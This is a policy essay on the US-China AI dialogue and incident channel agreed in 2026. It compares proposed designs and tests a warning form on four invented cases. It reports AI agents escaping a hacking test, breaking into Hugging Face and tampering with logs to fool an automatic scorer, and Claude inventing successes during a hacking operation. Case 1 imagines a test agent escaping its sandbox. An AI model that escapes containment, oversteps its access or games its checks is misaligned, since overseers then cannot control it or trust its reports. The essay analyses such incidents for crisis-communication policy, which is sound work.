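MacCarthy and Schonander thought the turning point came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems first. That group has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks therefore knew a model could find flaws in their software but couldn't use it to look for them.

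Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and expected talks on it to begin within four to eight weeks. China's Foreign Ministry gave a vaguer account. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, and spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

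The talks took about four months to arrange. On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) named AI in its headline but did not mention the American proposal.

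Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests another reason for the talks. It cites a CNN story of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot during the Iran war that spring. The chatbot produced a report that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the mission. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said he was not aware of the matter.

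Huxiu's writer admitted that neither government has linked this episode to the channel, but invited readers to compare the dates. These don't prove much, because Bessent had been talking about a protocol since May, and Reuters had reported in July that AI talks would take place in September. But the episode shows how a channel might help. If the Americans had boarded the ship, Beijing would have seen an armed raid, and only Washington could have explained that a chatbot's mistake had caused it.

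### Two versions of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published a list of eight outcomes the next day. The table compares the two documents' passages on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

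| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
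| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's list uses only "AI", and so did Xi in his speech on the White House lawn, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). For now the difference is only in wording, because the White House applies the new term to all AI. But if a small open-weight model were used in an attack, an American official might argue that it is not super intelligence, and a Chinese official could point to a text with no such limit.

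The Chinese version, which Caixin also published, translates "incident" as *shijian*, a broad word for an event, rather than *shigu*, an accident. The channel could therefore cover deliberate misuse as well as malfunctions, if both governments read it that way.

Bessent's "notification mechanism" had also become a "communication channel". A notification mechanism implies that one government tells the other about an incident, perhaps within a set time, while a communication channel only gives them a way to talk. In November, Bessent still described it as a direct channel for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither published text contains the words "alert" or "serious".

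The two governments also attach different purposes to the talks. On 28 September Guo said that the AI dialogue was a natural part of building "constructive strategic stability" between the countries, according to Sina News' *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会* (2026). Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, had noticed a similar split in how the two sides described the May summit: "Washington came away advertising deals. Beijing came away advertising a doctrine." Because Beijing counts the AI dialogue as part of the wider relationship, it may be tempted to suspend the talks when relations worsen, as it did with military talks in 2022.

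American officials put more emphasis on the dialogue's limits. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

China's list includes a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is unclear which line would carry news of a military AI error like the one over the cargo ship, because an AI system was involved but members of the armed forces would have had to explain it.

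### After Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account does not mention the channel.

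BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but does not list them. The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions human control only in general terms.

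In its September text, China had promised a November exchange under the new dialogue. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was that exchange or whether officials also held a working session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release.

By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open or published its rules. The missing details include:

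- which incidents should prompt a message, and who decides
- which office in each capital sends and receives messages, and whether anyone is on duty at night
- how soon a government should send a warning after it learns of an incident
- what the warning should contain, and whether the recipient must acknowledge it or keep it confidential
- whether the two sides will review an incident afterwards.

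Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had already pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify. According to Huxiu's writer, Washington wants warnings about serious threats to national security, while Beijing does not want one side to decide alone what "serious" means. Both concerns are reasonable. If each sender judges for itself, it can withhold a warning by calling an incident minor. If both sides must agree on how serious each incident is, they have to discuss it before deciding whether it warrants a warning. They would do better to agree on a list of examples in advance and let the sender apply it.

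Huxiu noted that Bessent led the American side but that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the hotline. Bessent and He Lifeng are both economic officials, which avoids the mismatch between the two sides' officials in Geneva, but neither runs an office that could work out at any hour why an AI model was misbehaving.

### Three designs

Researchers had proposed more detailed designs before the governments agreed on anything. After the May summit, Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlined a voluntary line for urgent notices between the two governments, which would also use it routinely between emergencies. The two sides would send only technical facts about an incident and would not use the line to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. They would use another channel for any attack that one side clearly attributes to the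 other's government.

Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department host the American end of the channel, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests new models under agreements with the main American laboratories. The State Department already has experience running the American end of the nuclear centres' link. In China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has more technical expertise and could pass a notice to specialists without first sending it up the political chain. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could lead, which would put CNCERT/CC close to the channel but would also put the internet censor in charge of it.

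Elmgren also worked with Godek on the institute's second proposal, a standing forum called the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It borrows its format from the two militaries' maritime talks. Its members would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff from both the civilian and military sides. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

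A short policy note, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, is more specific and would have each government report a serious incident within 48 hours. The note refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into CAISI in 2025, so it is probably older than the IAPS proposals.

| | IAPS incident channel | IAPS standing dialogue | 48-hour proposal |
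|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Malfunction, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, theft by third parties | Risks, incidents and each country's AI rules, with some military matters | Serious harm from any AI system |
| Host | State Department and CAISI; Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration | A coordinating group with subgroups | National AI safety bodies, through existing contact points |
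| Trigger | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Scheduled meetings, plus procedures still to be written | Death of or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or over an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Content | Technical facts, without attribution | Definitions, routine exchanges, reviews | A model card, the type of failure, whether it is contained, its effects and the next steps |
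| Deadline | None fixed | None fixed | 48 hours |

The low thresholds in the 48-hour proposal would produce many messages. A driverless car that seriously injured two passengers would qualify, though Beijing would have no use for that report. The $200,000 threshold is far below the financial thresholds in China's and California's own rules, so a government would be agreeing to tell its rival about incidents that companies don't have to report at home.

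The trigger in the IAPS channel, by contrast, is too narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident probably didn't need an "urgent large-scale response", so a similar break-in at a Chinese company might not qualify, even though the victim could easily mistake it for a state attack. Adding "or that the other government could mistake for a deliberate attack" to the definition would cover such cases, and would also have covered the boarding of the cargo ship.

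The proposal's 48-hour deadline runs from the time of the incident. OpenAI's slow discovery of the incident at Hugging Face shows that this is unworkable, so the deadline should run from when the government learns of an incident. Even then, 48 hours is far too long if an agent is still loose, and probably too short for a full account. A two-line notice within hours, followed by a longer report, would work better.

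The rule against attribution sensibly keeps accusations off the line, but it should leave a government free to identify itself as the source of an incident. The most valuable thing a sender can write about a loose agent is "this is ours, and nobody ordered it", which settles the question of blame.

The note's least realistic idea is for developers from both countries to review the reports together. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of copying its models, and it is very unlikely to let their engineers study its failures.

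The September agreement has the same two parts as the IAPS proposals, a regular dialogue and a line for incidents. Both are needed, because officials have to agree on definitions and forms before duty staff can use them. The weakness of the IAPS dialogue is that it would bring so many agencies and companies into one structure that a dispute over any of them could hold up the rest.

Other experts have recommended starting smaller. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed "selective sharing", beginning with discussions of incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, wanted a regular dialogue and a way to discuss incidents that cross borders. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had argued that even a "crisis management mechanism"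 with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. Within three months the governments agreed to a channel, though not to red lines.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar suggestion in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao proposed that the relevant agencies begin by naming emergency contact points for AI, which could later become a fuller crisis mechanism. Xiao proposed this because companies and universities know most about how advanced models fail, but only governments can handle a national crisis, and neither government has yet connected the two groups well.

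### Would China charge a price for taking part?

Elmgren and Koh expected American officials to worry that China would demand concessions for joining, as it had with earlier arrangements. They replied that neither side can demand concessions for something it needs itself. They pointed to Xi's repeated calls for systems to monitor technology, give warning and respond to emergencies, and to his concern about "technological loss of control".

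Events in September support them. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and He Lifeng still came to New York twelve days later. According to Huxiu, Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda. The published texts don't show that Washington conceded anything for the channel, but the channel is in the same package as a tariff deal and an extended trade truce, so outsiders can't rule out that Washington made concessions to get it.

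A more likely problem is that one side will later withdraw from the channel in protest over something else. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI and, in the next paragraph, warned the United States about Taiwan. Washington tightened limits on advanced chip exports just before that meeting, according to BigGo Finance, although Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. American governments have also left such arrangements, as the Biden administration did in 2022 with the cybercrime group it shared with Russia. The two governments could agree in writing not to suspend the channel over an unrelated dispute. Either could easily break that promise, but doing so would at least be embarrassing.

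### Would anyone answer?

China left calls from Washington unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and Elmgren and Koh hoped that civilian hosts and regular use would make calls more likely to be answered. The argument for civilian hosts is weaker, because the unanswered calls were on the leaders' line, which the military didn't run. Regular use is more promising, as the nuclear centres' routine notices suggest.

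Permission is the bigger obstacle on the Chinese side. Chan stressed that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese officials a "green light from the top". Beijing could authorise duty staff in advance to acknowledge any notice without asking their superiors. The acknowledgement would only confirm receipt.

### Would warnings give away too much?

The recipient of a notice about a failed model learns something about the model. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials have argued for safety talks with China on the grounds that they give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that article would have a good reason to say little, and an American official should assume that Beijing expects the same benefit.

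The proposals differ widely in how much they expose. The 48-hour proposal asks for a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. For a public model, this usually reveals nothing new because the developer has already published the card. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased, and Beijing would have learned from its card how far ahead OpenAI was. The IAPS channel is safer because it needs only the facts of the incident, and it is voluntary, so the sender can leave out anything sensitive.

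Chan's idea of starting with public incidents avoids the problem almost entirely, but the recipient learns little that it couldn't have read in the news. The two sides could still practise by filling in the form for a well-known incident and finding out which fields they interpret differently.

### Does Washington set the agenda?

Xiao raised this objection but put much of the blame on Beijing. China has asked for substantive technical talks but has not published an agenda or specific aims, so the United States has shaped most of the proposed topics and the public story around them. The notification proposal, for example, came from the United States. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten controls on China anyway.

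The September text is more balanced than the proposal before it. It gives risks and benefits equal weight, which suits China's emphasis on development, and drops the reference to national security. Tian reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that the People's Daily had called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation before the talks began, so Beijing was not simply yielding to American pressure.

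Chinese experts have also proposed much of an agenda. Xiao would start with misuse by non-state groups, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, then move to malfunctions, where the two sides could agree on ways to test models and report incidents. A third, less sensitive subject would be AI's effects on children and jobs. An expert quoted by China Daily gave a similar list of shared risks, which included crisis communication and the protection of critical infrastructure, and described cooperation as "responsible self-protection". Both lists overlap heavily with Bessent's. Beijing could answer the objection by publishing its own draft definition of an incident. Washington would then have to respond to a Chinese text.

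Xiao gave another reason for Washington to do more than inform China. Hugging Face contained OpenAI's agents with the help of an open-source model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer better known as Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List.

### Wider routes

A communication line between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries. Germany would not have learned through it that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. Elmgren and Koh accepted this limitation because the two countries lead in AI and a larger group would take longer to agree. Three wider routes might include other countries, but each has a difficulty.

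Government AI safety institutes would understand the warnings best. Several countries set up an international network of these institutes in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, but it left out China. MacCarthy and Schonander called this unfortunate and thought that the Chinese-American talks might one day grow into a broader network, as long as it did not regulate anyone. The 48-hour proposal would link the American institute directly to CnAISDA, a Chinese association of research institutions, so that scientists on both sides could discuss a failure without going through diplomats. But neither body can order a company to stop a model, and a research association is unlikely to have staff on call at night.

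The United Nations has the widest membership. A government could already use the UN's directory of cyber contacts to report a break-in by an AI agent, which is still a cyber incident. But the directory has no agreed form for reporting AI incidents, and some states don't answer even its test messages. The Trump administration is also hostile to any larger UN role in AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

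China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao noted that some people in Washington see it as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. If each power shares incident reports only within its own group, warnings will reach its partners but won't pass between the two rivals, where misunderstanding is most dangerous.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, the group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Governments have not yet agreed on any text.

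Disclosure is slower than warning, and a compact would not provide a duty officer to take calls. It could still help the incident channel, because a government can warn a rival only about incidents that companies have reported to it. The compact would also bring in Russia, which is not part of the channel.

The United States may be hard to persuade, since it has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. It might accept a narrower agreement in which governments promise to tell each other about dangerous incidents and each decides what to require of its own companies. Trump and Xi have already agreed to something close to that.

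## What would a useful warning say in four test cases?

Washington and Beijing have not published what a message on their incident channel should contain. The four cases below are invented, though some details come from real incidents. Each uses the same seven-field form, which covers what happened, when, which systems it affected, whether the sender has contained it, what the recipient should look for, what the sender doesn't know, and a contact.

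Existing templates supply most of these fields. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, the policy note with the 48-hour deadline, includes the type of failure, containment and effects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has drafted standard components for compulsory AI incident reports, including the type of incident. But regulators read such reports after the event, while the recipient of a warning has to act on incomplete facts. The recipient therefore needs to know what to search for and what the sender is unsure of.

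Hugging Face covered nearly all of this in its public notice of 16 July 2026. It described the break-in and the repairs, admitted it didn't know which model the attacker had used, advised users to replace their access tokens, and gave an email address for questions.

### What crisis exercises have found

Most exercises on AI incidents have tested one government at a time. In June 2024 CISA held the first US federal exercise with companies on an AI security incident. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours practising how their organisations would share information.

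Americans and Chinese have role-played an AI accident in unofficial talks, which a former senior US official described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In the scenario, a weapon hit a plane and killed its pilot, and the country responsible had to show that an algorithm was at fault. The countries were fictional, but the players soon recognised that between the United States and China "nobody's going to believe either side". The official thought a government could make such a claim credible only by doing extensive work on safety standards and transparency beforehand. This is an American participant's account, but Xiao, at Tsinghua University, also warned that a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

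*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, but they couldn't do both. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own, and all four groups said a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would have helped.

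A believable message on the first day could have spared the players a week of planning against the wrong enemy. But every player advised Washington, and research analysts made up nearly all of two groups. The exercise is good evidence of what American officials would want to know, but it doesn't show that Beijing would tell them.

The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on years of simulations with Chinese participants, warns that American leaders may misread a slow reply and that Chinese officials are reluctant to pass bad news upward. A message should therefore request a simple acknowledgement and give the time of the next message.

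An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, questioned whether an AI hotline would be worth having, given the record of earlier crisis lines. It favored unofficial talks that work through practical cases. Governments could use such talks to test a form before duty officers need it.

### Case 1: A test agent breaks into a Chinese site

Suppose that in March 2027 an American laboratory is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes and breaks into a site in Hangzhou that hosts AI models. Two days later the laboratory discovers that its agent is responsible and calls the US government, which sends Beijing this message at 03:10 UTC on 10 March:

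| Field | Message |
|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent that an American company was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into your model-hosting site in Hangzhou. The company did not instruct it to attack anyone. No US government agency took part in the test. |
| When | The agent entered the site at 21:40 UTC on 7 March. The company identified its agent as the source at 22:30 UTC on 9 March and stopped the test at 23:15. |
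| Systems affected | Servers that process uploaded datasets. The agent copied three access keys and two private code repositories. We have no sign that it changed any hosted model, but we cannot see the site's logs. |
| Contained? | Partly, as of 03:00 UTC on 10 March. The company has cut its test systems off from the internet. The agent may have left accounts or programs on the site that still work. |
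| What to look for | We attach four network addresses, two account names and fingerprints of the three keys. Please cancel any key that matches and check every account opened since 7 March. |
| What we don't know | Whether the agent entered other systems in China. Whether copies of it are running outside the company. |
| Contact | Washington duty desk, day and night, reference 2027-001. Please confirm receipt. We will write again by 15:00 UTC today, even if we have nothing new. |

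A key's fingerprint is a short code computed from the key. The site can compute the fingerprints of its own keys and check them against those in the message, but anyone who intercepts the message can't recover a key from its fingerprint.

The company would withhold the model's name, its abilities, and the software flaw that let the agent escape. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's product, and describing such a flaw to Beijing before a fix was ready would endanger the product's other users. The US government would leave out anything its spies had seen on the Hangzhou site. The site's owners would be reluctant to send their logs to Washington.

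The recipient can check the source without trusting the sender. Besides the matching credentials and server name, OpenAI and Hugging Face had both found the same account on an outside storage service. The Hangzhou site could compare such details in minutes.

That would confirm whose agent it was, but not that the attack was an accident. Chinese investigators would want the agent's records but might not trust them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the logs its monitors used, but an outsider would have to trust OpenAI on that. The site's own logs would be better evidence, because they would show whether the agent was looking for test answers or customers' secrets,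 and whether the intrusion stopped when Washington said it did.

A joint review could settle more, but the official who described the role-play doubted that either country would let the other's government lead an investigation into its military accident. A company's accident might be easier to review jointly, since the laboratory could hire outside investigators and let Beijing ask them questions.

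The time in the containment field matters. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the family of unreleased models behind the break-in had stopped. On 29 July they found another version still in use. An unqualified "yes" in that field on 23 July would have been wrong, and Beijing might have taken the error for a lie.

Beijing could publish the message and call it a confession. Washington could send the same text to cover a real spying operation, although it would then lose the use of the stolen keys. The precedent to avoid is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when Washington also had a mistake to explain and Beijing didn't take its call. A written notice would still reach the Hangzhou engineers if Chinese leaders were too angry to talk, provided the duty officer had permission to pass it on.

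### When should the clock start?

The 48-hour limit in the proposal starts at the incident. The table shows the deadlines that different starting points would have set if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese site on the dates they attacked Hugging Face.

| Clock starts | Date in 2026 | Deadline | What OpenAI knew by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early alert about the hacking test | 27 June | 29 June | Agents were probing its internal network |
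| The break-in | 11 July | 13 July | Nothing about the break-in |
| The alert that led to the discovery | 19 July | 21 July | Its agents were responsible |
| Identification of the source | 20 July | 22 July | Its agents were responsible |

If the clock starts at the break-in, the deadline passes six days before OpenAI sees the alert that leads to the answer.

Detection seems a fairer starting point, and in this case it gives almost the same deadline as identification. But the two governments could argue about which alert counts as detection. A Chinese official could say that the June alert did, and that a warning on 21 July was 22 days late.

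The date of identification is clearer, but counting from it rewards a company that is slow to investigate. Starting the government's deadline when the company calls doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide when the company must call.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, tested rules for escalating incidents on real cases. They argued that a few kinds of incident, including theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control, should trigger an alert before anyone has confirmed harm, because no single organisation can see the whole path from failure to damage.

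Their argument supports two separate deadlines. A laboratory would send its own government a two-line notice within hours of learning that an agent had reached the internet without permission. The 48 hours for a full message to the rival state would start when the laboratory or its government identified the source. Under this rule, OpenAI would have notified Washington in late May, when an internal team saw agents getting online. That notice would not have helped Beijing at the time, but US officials could have compared it with Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and asked OpenAI to check, four days before it found the answer.

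The victim's government can also send the form, with the source left blank. If a Chinese site had found the name of an American company's server in its logs, Beijing could have asked Washington to contact the company. Asking a question would also avoid accusing the United States of an attack.

### Case 2: A gang attacks hospitals in both countries

Suppose a gang locks hospitals' records and demands money. It uses a Chinese open-weight model on rented computers to write its break-in tools, and an American AI service to sort stolen files and translate ransom notes. In the gang's account, the American provider finds a list of 40 hospitals, 14 of them in China. The Chinese developer knows nothing about the attacks because the gang downloaded its model. Washington writes:

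- **What happened:** A criminal group is breaking into hospitals and locking their records.
- **When:** The attacks began on 2 April. The group plans to attack the rest of its list on 9 April.
- **Systems affected:** We attach the names of 14 Chinese hospitals. The group claims to have entered five of them. We have not confirmed this.
- **Contained?** No. The provider closed the group's account on 5 April, but the group has other tools.
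- **What to look for:** We attach six network addresses. Check for remote-control software that hospital staff did not install.
- **What we don't know:** Who the members are, where they live, and whether the list is complete.
- **Contact:** The duty desk, and the provider's security team through the desk.

Beijing could answer with whatever CNCERT/CC finds in the Chinese hospitals' logs, which might help the 26 hospitals outside China.

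*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers facing a similar crisis. In the scenario, criminals first misused a fictional national model called FlowGPT. Then a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost the influence they had through FlowGPT's developer. Participants found that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also spent time arguing over whether they faced a crisis, because nobody had set a threshold in advance.

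A main issue in those sessions was whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. Sharing is easier to justify in this case because Washington tells Beijing only about hospitals in China, and neither government has to reveal which of its own hospitals are vulnerable.

The provider would withhold the payment details behind the account until police asked for them, and would not explain how it had spotted the gang. American agencies would leave out anything they had learned from intercepted messages. Washington should also leave out the name of the Chinese model, because a hospital doesn't need it to find an intruder and Beijing would probably read it as an attack on a Chinese company. Chinese organizations are suspicious of American models too. Xiao recalled that the China National Vulnerability Database had reported what it called a backdoor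 in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally.

A hospital can check the warning by searching its logs for the addresses. The gang's claims may be false, since Claude made up some of the successes it reported when GTG-1002 used it for hacking. The message therefore lists claimed and confirmed break-ins separately.

The provider's list shows which Chinese hospitals have weak defences, so American spies could misuse it. The provider can reduce this risk by sending the list to CNCERT/CC and to its own government at the same time. A hostile sender could also add the address of a legitimate medical service so that hospitals would cut themselves off from it. Staff should look up each address before they block it.

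The failure of September 2026 is the most likely to recur. Chinese companies whose passwords had reached Anthropic could learn of it only from a public report accusing other Chinese companies. The hospitals have only until 9 April to act, while an accusation can wait a few weeks.

### Case 3: A provider finds the other state's spies

Suppose an American provider discovers that someone has used its model to break into nine American defence suppliers, and concludes from the targets and the operators' habits that they work for Chinese intelligence. Filling in the form honestly would help the spies:

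| Field | Honest answer | What the spies would learn |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Someone used our service to break into defence suppliers | The provider has caught them |
| When | Since January | How long they went unnoticed |
| Systems affected | Nine companies, by name | Which of their other victims have noticed nothing |
| Contained? | At six of the nine | Where they still have access |
| What to look for | Network addresses and malware | What they need to replace |
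| What we don't know | How they entered two of the companies | Which method still works |
| Contact | The duty desk | Nothing |

In this case, Beijing has no hospital to protect and no reason to check the claim, because the relevant Chinese office would already know if it were true. The provider should close the accounts, help the nine companies remove the intruders and tell its own government, which can warn its allies and decide when to protest through diplomats. If a Chinese provider caught the NSA using its model, it would have the same reasons to keep the details off the channel.

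Using the channel anyway would invite abuse from both sides. Washington could send accusations to build a public record that Beijing had ignored them, and Beijing could suspend the channel in protest, leaving no line open for Case 1. The American message accusing Moscow in October 2016 led to a similar stalemate. Elmgren and Koh were right to route incidents elsewhere when one side clearly attributes them to the other's government.

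The decision is harder when the provider is only fairly sure that a state is involved. A practical test is whether the sender would mind if the attackers read the message. In the hospital case, the sender would not mind much, because the gang already knows it has lost its account and the warning still helps hospitals the gang hasn't attacked yet. In this case, only the attackers would benefit from reading the message.

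The rules should include an exception for spying operations that endanger lives. Suppose the spies' AI agent is about to shut down a chemical plant's cooling system, though its operators probably don't intend this. Washington could write that an agent inside the plant is endangering lives and ask anyone who can stop it to do so, without mentioning who sent it. If the government receiving the message sent the agent, it would want to know about the danger. Otherwise, it could reply that it had nothing to stop.

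### Case 4: An AI system breaks encryption that both countries use

Suppose an American laboratory's unreleased model finds a way to break an encryption method that banks in both countries use. The attack takes a day on ordinary computers. Washington could fill in the form, but the most useful details would be missing:

| Field | What Washington could write | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
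| What happened | An AI system found a weakness in widely used encryption | How the attack works |
| When | This year | The date, and whether the NSA already knew |
| Systems affected | Six methods that users should replace | Which of the six is broken |
| Contained? | No, the weakness is in the mathematics | How many people know the details |
| What to look for | Nothing, because reading a copied message leaves no trace | Any intelligence that someone is using the attack |
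| What we don't know | Whether anyone else has found it | What American spies know about Chinese research |
| Contact | The US standards agency, NIST | The researchers' names |

The laboratory would probably agree to keep the attack secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their findings in December 2026. The NSA would have the strongest reason to withhold the rest, since it could use the attack to read Chinese messages until the banks changed their encryption. Listing six methods offers only weak protection, because a team with capable models can search for flaws in all six at once.

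If a Chinese laboratory made the discovery, it might not be legally allowed to tell any foreigner. China's 2021 rules let a finder give undisclosed details of a flaw to a product's foreign maker, but a mathematical method has no maker. It isn't clear that the rules cover mathematics, so a cautious laboratory would ask the government first.

Beijing could check the warning by creating a new key, encrypting a meaningless message with it and asking Washington to return the contents. A correct answer would prove the claim without revealing how the attack works. But Beijing would also learn which encryption method was broken and that Washington could read anything Chinese banks had encrypted with it, so the NSA would almost certainly refuse.

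Without that proof, Beijing might suspect a trick, though it can protect itself by choosing its own replacement. China's intelligence service could also use the warning as a hint about where to search, then attack American banks that were slow to upgrade.

A duty officer couldn't send such a message alone. Under the VEP, the American process for deciding whether to keep software flaws secret, agencies have five working days only to declare that they have a stake. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued that leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, weigh economic and security interests, and authorise the next step. Here, a process might also end in a decision to say nothing. That would risk repeating the case of EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA reported only after someone had stolen it.

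Beijing can realistically expect at most the advice that everyone else gets. As with an ordinary software flaw, a private warning to Beijing would leave American banks exposed, so Washington would do better to publish the advice for everyone. It could still use the incident channel to make a short call to Beijing an hour before publication, so that security staff at Chinese banks are at their desks when the advice comes out.
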